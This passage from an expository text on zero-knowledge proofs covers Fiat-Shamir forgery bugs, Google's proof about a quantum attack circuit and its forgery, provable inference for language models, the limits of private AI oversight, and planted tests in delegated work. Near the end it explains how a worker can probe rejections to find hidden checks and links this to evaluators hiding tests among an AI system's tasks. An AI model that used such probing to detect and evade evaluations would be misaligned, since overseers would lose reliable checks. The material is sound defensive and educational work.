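4. The verifier repeats those two encryptions to check that they match, and accepts the round if the colours differ.

The encryption serves as a commitment. It hides the colours, but the prover cannot change them after seeing which line the verifier picked.

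In each round the verifier sees two different colours, and all six ordered pairs are equally likely. The prover reshuffles the colours before every round, so the verifier cannot reconstruct the colouring by combining what it sees in many rounds.

A simulator that has no colouring can produce the same view. It picks a line, gives its two ends different random colours, colours everything else arbitrarily, and encrypts the result. If the verifier asks about that line, the simulator opens the ciphertexts for its two ends. Otherwise it restores the verifier to its earlier state and tries again. On a graph with 1,000 lines, this takes about 1,000 attempts per round. The method also works for dishonest verifiers, because the encryption hides which line the simulator prepared.

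A zero-knowledge proof for three-colouring also works for every other claim in NP, because a fast procedure translates any such claim into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. Someone with a witness for the claim can translate it into a three-colouring of the graph. For example, a prover can show that some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula without revealing whether any such choice gives two particular variables the same value.

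### How many rounds are enough

If a graph has no three-colouring, any colours the prover commits to leave at least one bad line. In a graph with m lines, the verifier picks a bad one with probability at least 1/m. A dishonest prover therefore survives k rounds with probability at most

(1 − 1/m)ᵏ.

To bring this below a chosen error ε, the verifier needs about m × ln(1/ε) rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm.

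The smallest graph without a three-colouring has four points and six lines, one between each pair of points. With only three colours, the prover must leave at least one line with the same colour at both ends, so they pass each round with probability at most 5/6.

| Lines in the graph | Rounds for an error of one in a million | Rounds for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76 | 487 |
| 1,000 | 13,809 | 88,679 |
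| 1,000,000 | about 14 million | about 89 million |

The prover must encrypt the colour of every point in every round, and a realistic claim translates into a very large graph. The result shows what is possible, but practical systems use other methods. Many turn the steps of a computation into equations and test them at random values, where a single test is very likely to catch a false claim.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

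The protocols above need a verifier present to send challenges, and each proof convinces only that verifier. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute the challenge by hashing the commitment. The prover can then publish a proof that anyone can check later.

In the toy version of Schnorr's protocol, the prover hashes 23, 2, the public value 13 and the commitment 8. If the hash gives 4, the prover computes the response 9 and publishes 8 and 9. A reader computes the same hash and checks that 2^9 and 8 × 13^4 leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

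To sign a message, the prover includes it in the hash. To save space, a Schnorr signature contains the challenge and the response but not the commitment. The reader recovers the commitment by dividing 2⁹ by 13⁴, which gives 8, and confirms that hashing 8 with the message gives the challenge, 4. At the sizes Schnorr proposed in 1991, a signature took 212 bits, less than half the length of an RSA signature.

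The method assumes that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, so the prover cannot predict the challenge before choosing a commitment, just as in a live conversation. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the method is sound under this assumption. According to *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025), nearly all systems for short non-interactive proofs rely on the method remaining sound with a real hash function.

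Even an ideal hash gives a dishonest prover an advantage over a conversation, where the verifier sees every failed attempt. The prover can try commitments in private until one gives a convenient challenge, and a computer can make a million attempts in seconds. The chance of success per attempt therefore has to be far smaller than in a conversation, typically around 2⁻¹²⁸.

Repeated rounds are much harder to cheat when every challenge depends on the commitments from all the rounds. Suppose a dishonest prover has to pass 76 rounds on the four-point graph. If the prover computes each round's challenge from that round's commitments alone, it can redo only the rounds that fail, and will finish after an average of about 91 single-round attempts. If it instead has to hash the commitments for all 76 rounds together and take all 76 challenges from the result, one failed round forces it to retry the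 whole set, and the expected number of attempts at the set is about a million.

### Leaving something out of the hash

The hash has to cover everything that the challenge is supposed to come after. Suppose that a prover using Schnorr's protocol hashes only the commitment and leaves out the public value. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a post on a research forum, gives the formula for a forgery. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* has the forger choose the public value last:

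1. Pick a commitment whose exponent you do not know, such as 3.
2. Hash it. Suppose the challenge is 4.
3. Pick any response, such as 6. The check requires 2⁶ = 18 to equal 3 times the fourth power of the public value, so that fourth power must be 6.
4. Compute 6³ = 216, which is 9 modulo 23. This is the value needed, because 9⁴ = 6.

The forger publishes 9 as their public value, with a valid proof that they know its exponent. In a group of realistic size, they would not know the exponent. Including the public value in the hash prevents this forgery, because changing the value would change the challenge. Schnorr's original signatures safely left the public value out of the hash because a trusted authority had already certified each user's key.

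The same mistake is more damaging in systems that prove the results of whole programs. In *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), the security company OtterSec reports finding it in six such systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each computed some challenges before hashing all the values that the verifier would use with them. Once the challenges are fixed, the final check is often a simple equation in the value that was left out of the hash. For example, if the check is 5v + 3 = 1 modulo 17, a forger sets v = 3. Some of the systems required solving several equations together, or a quadratic, but this was still easy. OtterSec challenged readers to use two of the bugs to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

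The developers of four of the systems fixed the problem within a week of OtterSec's report. Expander's developers took about three months, and Ceno's took about four.

OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake recurs. Academic papers usually describe the interactive version, where the order of messages prevents the problem, and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In a system with several modules, the programmers of each may assume that another module hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, which tempts programmers to skip values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests do not catch the mistake because they run an honest prover.

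Two such bugs affected confidential transfers on the Solana blockchain. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* describes the first, which a researcher reported in April 2025. Auditors had already reviewed the program that contained it. The foundation's June *Post Mortem* (2025) describes the second, which could have let an attacker mint unlimited tokens or drain a victim's confidential balance. Engineers disabled the proof program while auditors examined it again. The foundation knew of no exploits of either bug, and hardly anyone was using confidential transfers yet.

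The June bug was in a proof that at least one of two claims is true, without revealing which. The prover chooses a challenge for the claim they cannot prove and simulates that half of the conversation. The other half must use the challenge that makes the two challenges add up to the verifier's. According to zkSecurity, the company whose researcher found the bug, Solana's program did not include a prover-chosen challenge in the hash.

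A reviewer can list every value in the verifier's equations and find the line of code that hashes it. That line has to run before the program computes any challenge used with the value. A quick test is to change one public input and see whether the later challenges change. Programmers can also make the software automatically hash everything it reads from the proof. This does not cover public inputs that arrive separately, a gap that caused a flaw in Binius64, which used a design of this kind.

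Hashing the right inputs is not enough if the verifier then computes a challenge incorrectly. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov found this error in a real verifier and described it in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*. The error was in the last challenge, which combines several checks into one.

The Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force, is working on a common specification. In its 2025 draft, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, the hash starts with identifiers for the protocol, the session and the claim. The latest version (Orrù and Yun, 2026) was still a draft in November 2026.

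### Programs that compute their own challenge

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that a standard kind of proof system can fail even when the prover hashes everything correctly. Most earlier examples of such failures used protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

Arnon and Yogev explain the idea with a protocol of that artificial kind. A prover claims to know a secret input w for which a program C outputs y. The prover first fixes C by publishing a short digest of it. The rest goes as follows:

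1. The prover sends a commitment to w.
2. The verifier replies with a random string.
3. The prover reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C outputs y, or if C outputs a 0 followed by the random string.

The second way to pass does no harm when the prover and verifier interact, because the prover has to fix C and w before seeing the random string. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the string is a hash of the commitment and the other public data, so a program can compute it. A dishonest prover writes a program that takes w, computes the commitment to w and then the hash, and outputs a 0 followed by the hash. The verifier accepts, although C never outputs y.

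Khovratovich and his colleagues attacked systems based on GKR, a protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum for checking large computations. GKR has no deliberate second way to pass, but its verifier starts by reducing all of a program's outputs to one number. With two outputs a and b and a random challenge r, that number is (1 − r)a + rb. Suppose the prover claims that both outputs are 0, so the number should be 0. If the program can compute r and gets 5, it can output a = 5 and b = 4. The verifier's number is then (1 − 5) × 5 + 5 × 4 = 0, which matches the false claim.

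The attack works for every choice of hash function, though the attacker has to write a different program for each. The researchers also showed how to rewrite any program so that it gives the same outputs as the original on every input, but lets them "prove" any output they like. Testing the new program would not reveal anything wrong. However, the attack only works if users accept proofs about a program the attacker wrote.

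Experts disagree about how much this matters. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the result exciting in theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the examples are still "highly contrived". The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), is more worried that idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are insecure in the real world. Both views fit the evidence so far. The attack does not forge a proof about an ordinary program that its users wrote themselves, but it rules out a general guarantee for every program.

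Arnon and Yogev consider a ban on programs that can compute the hash an impractical defence, because designers make hash functions simple and build proof systems to handle large computations. Some systems also prove that they have checked earlier proofs, which requires computing the hash inside the program.

They propose adding a slow puzzle instead. The prover hashes the commitment to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the solution along with everything else to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle must take more steps than the program can perform, so the program cannot work out its own challenge. The prover cannot put the solution in w either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to w. The verifier does little extra work, since checking a solution is fast. Bitcoin's puzzles would not work, because a lucky guess can solve one immediately.

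Arnon and Yogev proved that this resists attack in an idealised model where programs can also query the random oracle. The ordinary Fiat–Shamir method fails in the same model. Their proof covers protocols with three messages, so it does not cover GKR, which has many rounds. They also warn that a real hash function could have weaknesses the model leaves out.

A computer-checked proof of soundness may not cover the version of a protocol that people run. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves that a GKR-based protocol is sound when the verifier picks its challenges at random. The software in use computes the challenges with a hash instead, using the Fiat–Shamir method, and the paper makes no security claim about that version.

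## Zero-knowledge proofs in use, from a withheld attack to AI outputs based on private data

In March 2026, researchers at Google announced a way to break elliptic-curve cryptography using fewer quantum computing resources than earlier methods. They kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it. It attacks secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use for signatures. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Shor's algorithm could recover a private key using either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

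A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit built from hundreds of physical ones. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates take up most of the running time. The lowest earlier count was about 200 million Toffoli gates, with roughly twice as many qubits.

### What Google proved

Shor's algorithm spends most of its time adding points on the curve, so Google's proof covers a circuit (a sequence of gates) for a single addition. There are two versions. In the first, Google proves that it has a circuit with a particular published hash that:

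- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 17 million operations in total, and an average of 2.7 million Toffoli gates (counting one similar kind of gate as well)
- correctly adds points on secp256k1 for all 9,024 test inputs, which come from hashing the circuit itself.

The circuit in the second version uses more qubits, up to 1,425, but only 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

As in the Fiat–Shamir method, the hash keeps Google from picking convenient test inputs. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of all inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests would be less than 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, which is below 2⁻¹³⁰. That is too small for Google to get a bad circuit through by trying repeatedly. The circuit can get a few additions wrong, because this only makes Shor's algorithm fail occasionally.

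To make the proof, the researchers wrote an ordinary program that reads a circuit, simulates it on the test inputs and counts its gates. They ran this program in SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that a program ran correctly on a secret input. The final step uses Groth16, a proof system that needs a set-up ceremony. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, and the researchers point out that a quantum computer powerful enough to run Google's attack could therefore also forge the proof.

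The proof does not cover the rest of the attack. The full algorithm needs 28 additions, each with three table lookups that cost 2¹⁶ Toffoli gates apiece. For the first circuit, this gives

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million gates,

and the lookups add 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both totals fit within the announced limits. Readers can check this step themselves because it uses published methods. The hardware estimates are much less certain. Google calculated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key appears, but this assumes a far larger machine than anyone has built, with about one error per thousand operations.

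### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits announced that it had beaten Google's figures. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presents a proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verifier accepted the proof even though no such quantum circuit exists.

The company had found bugs in Google's checking program and had not broken the proof system itself. The program skipped some safety checks on its input, presumably to reduce the computation needed for proving. A malformed circuit could therefore use Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and the forged circuit used about 6 million. The program also let circuits erase bits, which reversible quantum gates cannot do, and this made the arithmetic much easier.

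The proof system had correctly shown that the program accepted a secret input that it should have rejected. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version in April with the same circuits.

Anyone who relies on a proof like this therefore needs to review the checking program. The verification key used to check the proof corresponds to one compiled program. A reader can compile the published code, confirm that it gives the same key, and look for inputs that the code accepts but shouldn't. Google's corrected program has a new key, so nobody should accept proofs made for the old program.

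Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its checking program with clear instructions. Trail of Bits argues that with zero-knowledge proofs, readers no longer have to trust the experts who make a claim, but they do have to trust compilers, programming languages and proof systems.

### Whether secrecy was worthwhile

Google's researchers had published their earlier attack circuits in full. This time they worried that criminals or hostile governments could use the details before everyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. Security researchers often delay publishing flaws that are hard to fix, and replacing the cryptography in a blockchain is very hard. The team still wanted to publish how much computing the attack requires, since users who overestimate it may put off replacing their systems. They added a zero-knowledge proof because an unsupported claim could damage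 confidence in cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that Google consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to publish the same way.

About two months after Google withheld its circuits, Schrottenloher (2026) published comparable ones in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The paper explains the design and links to the code, so readers can check the circuits without a zero-knowledge proof.

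Craig Gidney, who found Google's improvement, had not expected the secret to last the year. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that the team had already published the main idea. The most resource-intensive part of adding two points is a multiplication, and four months earlier, in a paper about a different algorithm, the team had described how to multiply with fewer qubits. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and combined their ideas.

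Gidney gives three reasons why this kind of secrecy is likely to fail again:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks the publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The statistician George Dantzig once solved two open problems because he thought they were homework.
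- A proof shows who has the secret, so criminals or governments know whom to threaten.

He concludes: "We should just publish openly."

The evidence so far supports him on the first point. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to shrink the same kind of circuit. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that circuits from the competition need fewer resources than the limits Google proved for its low-gate version, though differences in how resources are counted rule out a formal ranking.

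The secret would have protected users only if it had lasted until they replaced their cryptography, which Google aims to do by 2029. The proof let people check Google's figures before anyone had reproduced the circuits, but publishing the circuits would also have allowed this. A team whose earlier papers revealed less might keep its secret longer.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show which AI model produced an answer. Someone who prompts a model over the internet gets back only text. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could tamper with the reply on its way to the user.

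A proof of inference (inference means running a trained model) addresses this in two steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.
2. With each reply, the provider proves that the committed model produces this reply from this prompt.

If the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights stay secret.

The proof needs an exact definition of what the model computes. Ordinary AI software rounds its results as it goes, so the answer can depend on the order of the steps. For example, if a computer keeps two significant digits, 100 + 4 rounds to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. But if it adds 4 + 4 first, 100 + 8 rounds to 110. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of a reply, and every later word may then change too.

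Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg (2026) reports that in one such system, *Sable*, the whole-number version of the Qwen2.5-32B model agrees with the original on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) 86.3% of the time. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so the provider has to give users that version's replies.

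Sable also has to prevent a dishonest prover from exploiting modular arithmetic. Dividing 20 by 17 leaves remainder 3, so a prover could claim that 4 × 5 is 3 and still pass a check modulo 17. Sable works modulo a prime of about two billion, and it rules out such substitutions by proving limits on the size of the numbers.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead keeps the original model and allows for rounding errors. The provider records the computation and proves that randomly chosen parts of it are within a set tolerance. This takes less work than proving everything, but at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

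### What these proofs cost

Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 803 seconds for a system called zkLLM to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). At one pass per token, a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. Sable avoids this by proving all the tokens together once the reply is finished.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's results on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The table compares these results with Solberg's and with a measurement of zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), though the hardware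 differs between rows.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one pass | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | 17–21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own software takes to compute them, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. FlashProve's ratio is about 72 to 94, measured against a faster commercial-style set-up.

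The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text. Sable covers a whole reply, including the model's random choices and where it stopped, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

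*Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a check that requires much less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. The client can check these values in about 12 milliseconds. However, each check covers only a small part of the computation and reveals the weights on that path.

FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol is sound and that a slow verifier they wrote follows it. A faster C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, agreed with the slow one on every test. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Google's forged proof came from a similar mismatch between the claim described and the claim the program checked.

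### When the model is wrong

A proof of inference does not show that the answer is right. If the committed model answers that 7 × 8 is 54, the provider can still prove that the model gave that answer. The proof also does not show that information from outside the model is true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of results from external tools, so the proof is valid even if the model repeats a false statement from a web page.

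If a program can check the answer, the provider can also run that program and prove that it accepted the answer, even if the check uses private data. The general result for problems in NP guarantees that a zero-knowledge proof of this exists.

But some answers need a check that no program can do. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give two examples:

- An AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that this is correct, but the employee does not want to hand over the records. Checking the conclusion takes a physician's judgement.
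- An AI system designs a drug molecule. A possible business partner wants evidence that it works, but the structure is a trade secret. Checking it takes a laboratory test, and anyone with a sample to test could analyse it and work out the structure.

The physician and the laboratory are oracles, since a computation can ask them questions but cannot look inside them. In the drug example, the prover has a secret molecule w and makes a public claim x about its properties. A checking procedure D, which can query the laboratory f, accepts if the results support the claim. The prover wants to show that some w exists for which

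Dᶠ(x, w) = 1,

without revealing w.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every such procedure. The result holds even if the verifier can take much longer than the original computation, provided the extra time is polynomial. It also rules out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about w but must not obtain a whole molecule that passes.

### The table behind the proof

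The proof uses a table of random bits. Each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and 0 means that the molecule passed. The prover claims that some molecule passed every test. A small version looks like this:

| Molecule | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
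| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No row here is all zeros, so the claim is false. In general, the table has m columns and 2ᵐ rows, and each row is all zeros with probability 2⁻ᵐ. With m = 100, someone who searched a billion rows would have about a 10⁻²¹ chance of finding a molecule that passes. But anyone who already knows such a molecule can use 100 queries to confirm that it passes.

Now suppose there were a private way to prove such claims. A cheating prover could try the following:

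1. Pick a row at random, such as 101, and pretend that its results are 0, 0, 0.
2. Run the honest prover's program, giving it these false results for row 101 and the real results for every other row.
3. Send the program's messages to the verifier.

The verifier can query the real table and has to reject the claim, since no molecule passes.

If molecule 101 really did pass all three tests and everything else were the same, an honest prover would send exactly the same messages, and the verifier would have to accept. The two tables differ only in row 101, so a verifier that never looks at that row cannot tell the two cases apart. The verifier therefore has to look at row 101 even when the prover is honest. It can only do so by asking about 101 by name, which means it has learned the secret molecule.

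The verifier is allowed to occasionally reject a true claim or accept a false one. For large tables, the chances of these two mistakes plus the chance that the verifier ends up with a passing molecule must add up to at least about 0.36, which is roughly the chance that a random table has no row of zeros. So if the verifier almost never makes a mistake, it learns a passing molecule at least about 36% of the time.

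Even a single query reveals the whole molecule, so checking only a few results does not avoid the problem. Reading the entire table would hide a verifier's interest in row 101, but a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows is too large to read.

The result shows that no single method can privately check every medical or drug claim, but it leaves open whether particular claims can be checked. In the random table, one molecule's results reveal nothing about another's, whereas similar molecules often behave similarly in a laboratory. Private checking may also be possible when the questions put to the oracle do not reveal the secret.

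### Adding a second AI system

The same limit applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. If both debaters know the secret, either one can give it to the judge. If only the debater defending the claim knows it, we can treat the opponent and the judge as a single verifier who exchanges messages with the defender. If the debate kept the secret from the opponent and the judge together, this verifier could check the claim without learning the secret, which is impossible for the random table. A second AI system can make checking faster, but it does not solve the privacy problem.

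### Signed answers

The verifier had to query row 101 because it had no other way to check that the results were genuine. If the laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers, anyone with the laboratory's public key can check the result without requesting it again.

Suppose molecule 101 passes all three tests. The private check then works as follows:

1. The company sends the molecule to the laboratory, which returns three signed results: "101, test 1, pass", "101, test 2, pass" and "101, test 3, pass".
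2. The company keeps the results secret. It proves in zero knowledge that it has signed passes for all three tests, that they are all for the same molecule, and that every signature is valid.
3. The partner checks the proof and learns only that the company has such a molecule.

Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so the standard methods for zero-knowledge proofs work again. If the company could prove a false claim, an extractor could recover the results it used, and at least one of them would have a forged signature. Chiesa and colleagues showed that this works for every procedure that queries an oracle, assuming that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Signatures also make fast verification possible. Earlier work had shown that, without further assumptions, no method lets a verifier check every such procedure quickly.

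Everyone has to trust the signer. The laboratory sees the molecule, and it must sign only genuine results and keep its signing key safe. If the key leaks, whoever has it can sign invented results, and the partner cannot check them for anything suspicious because the proof hides them. When the oracle is a database or another AI model, secure hardware can run it and sign its answers, but then everyone has to trust the hardware.

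Someone setting up such a system also has to decide what the signer should sign. A proof that some set of medical records supports the conclusion "fit to work" is useless, because the records might be someone else's. The public claim has to identify the employee, and the physician should confirm that the records belong to that person and are complete.

In the mathematical model, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but repeated laboratory tests can give different results. A company whose molecule fails could keep repeating the test until it passes, then use only the signed pass. To prevent this, the laboratory can include the number of attempts in each signed result, and the proof should then show that this number is acceptably small.

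## Checking delegated work with a secret the checker keeps

A checker who has no trusted signer to rely on can hide questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose a company sends a contractor 100 calculations and has secretly done 10 of them itself. A contractor who skips 20 and makes up the answers escapes only if all 10 planted tasks are among the 80 it did properly. The chance of that is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 9.5%.

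| Tasks skipped | Chance of escaping with 10 planted | Chance of escaping with 20 planted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 58% | 32% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.06% | about 1 in 11 million |

Planted tasks therefore catch a contractor who skips a lot of work, but usually miss a single wrong answer.

The company had to do a tenth of the work itself. A one-way function f can greatly reduce that work if the job is a search. Say a volunteer has to search a million keys for one that f maps to a target value. The organiser picks ten keys to plant from that range, computes f on each, and adds the results to the list of targets. The volunteer has to report every match, and cannot find the planted keys without searching for them. A volunteer who searches only 80% of the range has about an 11% chance of finding all ten. This method comes from *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle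 and Mironov, 2001). A volunteer who knew there were exactly ten planted keys could stop at the tenth match, so the organiser can vary the number.

Many projects instead send each task to several workers and compare the answers. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010) point out in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that this gives little protection against workers who collude.

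### What the worker must not learn

Planted tasks work only if the worker cannot tell them from real ones. If the planted tasks are shorter than the real ones, or the same ones appear in every batch, the worker can do only those and skip the rest.

The worker also must not learn which answers caused a rejection. Suppose the company sends data from the same 100 sensors every day and always checks the same 10. The worker gives a wrong answer for sensor 1 on the first day, sensor 2 on the second, and so on. Each rejection identifies a sensor the company checks, even if the company doesn't say which answer was wrong, because the worker changed only one. After 100 days the worker has found all 10 and can make up the other 90 answers from then on without getting caught. Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA used a server's one-bit answers in much the same way.

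The company can prevent this by choosing different sensors at random each day. Evaluators who hide tests among an AI system's ordinary tasks have to meet the same two conditions.

### Hidden and public coins

In the interactive proof described at the start, which shows that two graphs are different, every question is planted, because the verifier knows the right answer from its hidden coin toss.

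Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that if the prover has unlimited computing power, anything a verifier can check using hidden coin flips can also be checked using coin flips the prover sees. Their method turns the claim being checked into a claim about the size of a set. Sudan and Sastry (2003) describe this method in *6.841 Advanced Complexity* as proving "largeness".

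Take two graphs with six points and no symmetries, so that each has 6! = 720 different relabellings. If the graphs are the same apart from their labels, they share these 720. If they are different, there are 1,440 in total. The prover shows that the set is large:

1. The verifier openly picks a random function that gives every graph a number from 1 to 2,880, and a random target number.
2. The prover looks for a relabelled graph that has the target number, and sends it along with the relabelling.
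3. The verifier checks the number and confirms that the graph comes from one of the two originals.

The prover can succeed in about 39% of rounds if the set has 1,440 members, but only 22% if it has 720. After a few hundred rounds, the verifier can tell which is true. The prover sees every random choice but cannot make the set any bigger. (For graphs with symmetries, the protocol counts pairs of a relabelled graph and one of its symmetries, which gives the same totals.)

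According to Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, the conversion also ensures that the checker never rejects a true claim, even if it sometimes did in the original proof.

But the honest prover may have to work much harder. For graphs with 100 points, a brute-force search for the target would try about 10¹⁵⁸ relabellings. Secrets are still useful when the prover is an ordinary computer doing a job for a client.

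### Delegating a whole computation

A client who delegates work usually only has to worry about cheaters with limited computing power. Cryptographers use the term "argument" for a proof that is sound against such cheaters. In a designated-verifier argument, the verifier publishes a key and keeps a matching secret key that it needs to check the proof.

Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009), in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, showed how to delegate any computation this way. They start with a garbled circuit, a technique invented by Andrew Yao. Suppose the whole computation is one AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The client picks two random keys for each wire:

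| Wire | Key for 0 | Key for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 17 | 52 |
| Second input | 88 | 31 |
| Output | 64 | 29 |

The scheme then works as follows:

1. For each pair of input keys, the client encrypts the matching output key so that only someone with both input keys can read it. Keys 52 and 31 unlock 29, and the other three pairs unlock 64. The client shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to the worker.
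2. To compute 1 AND 0, the client sends the keys 52 and 88.
3. The worker can unlock only one ciphertext. It finds 64 and sends it back.
4. The client looks up 64 in its table and reads the answer, 0.

To pass off the answer as 1, the worker would have to guess the key 29. With 128-bit keys, it has practically no chance of guessing correctly. In a larger circuit, the output keys of one gate serve as input keys for the next. The client looks up only the final keys, so checking takes time proportional to the length of the answer, however long the computation was.

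This circuit is safe for only one input. If the client now asks for 1 AND 1, the worker learns 29 and has both output keys. Gennaro and colleagues fix this with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. For each input, the client makes a new encryption key and sends the wire keys encrypted with it. The worker goes through the garbled circuit under encryption and returns an encrypted output key, without seeing the wire keys, the client's input or the answer.

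Preparing the circuit takes at least as long as running the computation, so the client saves time only by using the circuit many times. If preparation takes as long as 100 runs, and each delegated run still takes the client 1% as long as a full run, delegation saves time overall from the 102nd run.

Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway, in *Adaptively Secure Garbling with Applications to One-Time Programs and Secure Outsourcing*, found a gap in Gennaro and colleagues' security proof. The proof relied on a result about garbled circuits that covers only inputs chosen before anyone sees the circuit, but here the worker has the circuit from the start and might influence what the client asks next. Gennaro and colleagues acknowledged the gap and suggested assuming that garbled circuits are secure in this situation too. Bellare and colleagues did not consider it a major problem, since Chung and colleagues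 had already reached the same goal without garbled circuits.

### Planting tests under encryption

Chung and colleagues' method is closer to planted tasks. In advance, the client encrypts a string of zeros, runs the computation on the ciphertext, and stores the result. Later it encrypts the real input and sends both ciphertexts in random order to the worker, which runs the computation on each. The client compares the result for the zeros with its stored copy and decrypts the other result to get the answer.

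The encryption makes the two inputs look alike, so a worker who wants to falsify only the real one has to guess which it is, and succeeds at most about half the time. To lower those odds, the client can send ten separate encryptions of the real input and ten tests, and accept only if all ten tests are right and all ten real results agree. To cheat, the worker has to falsify exactly the ten real copies, and the chance of picking them out is 1 in 184,756. The repetition removes the weakness of ordinary planted tasks, where a single wrong answer usually gets through.

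The client cannot simply send the same tests again, because the worker would recognise them. To reuse the tests, the client hides them by encrypting the whole message a second time, under a new key for each input.

### When the worker sees rejections

Both reusable schemes keep the same secret for many inputs, so they have the same problem as the company with its ten sensors. Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan call it the rejection problem.

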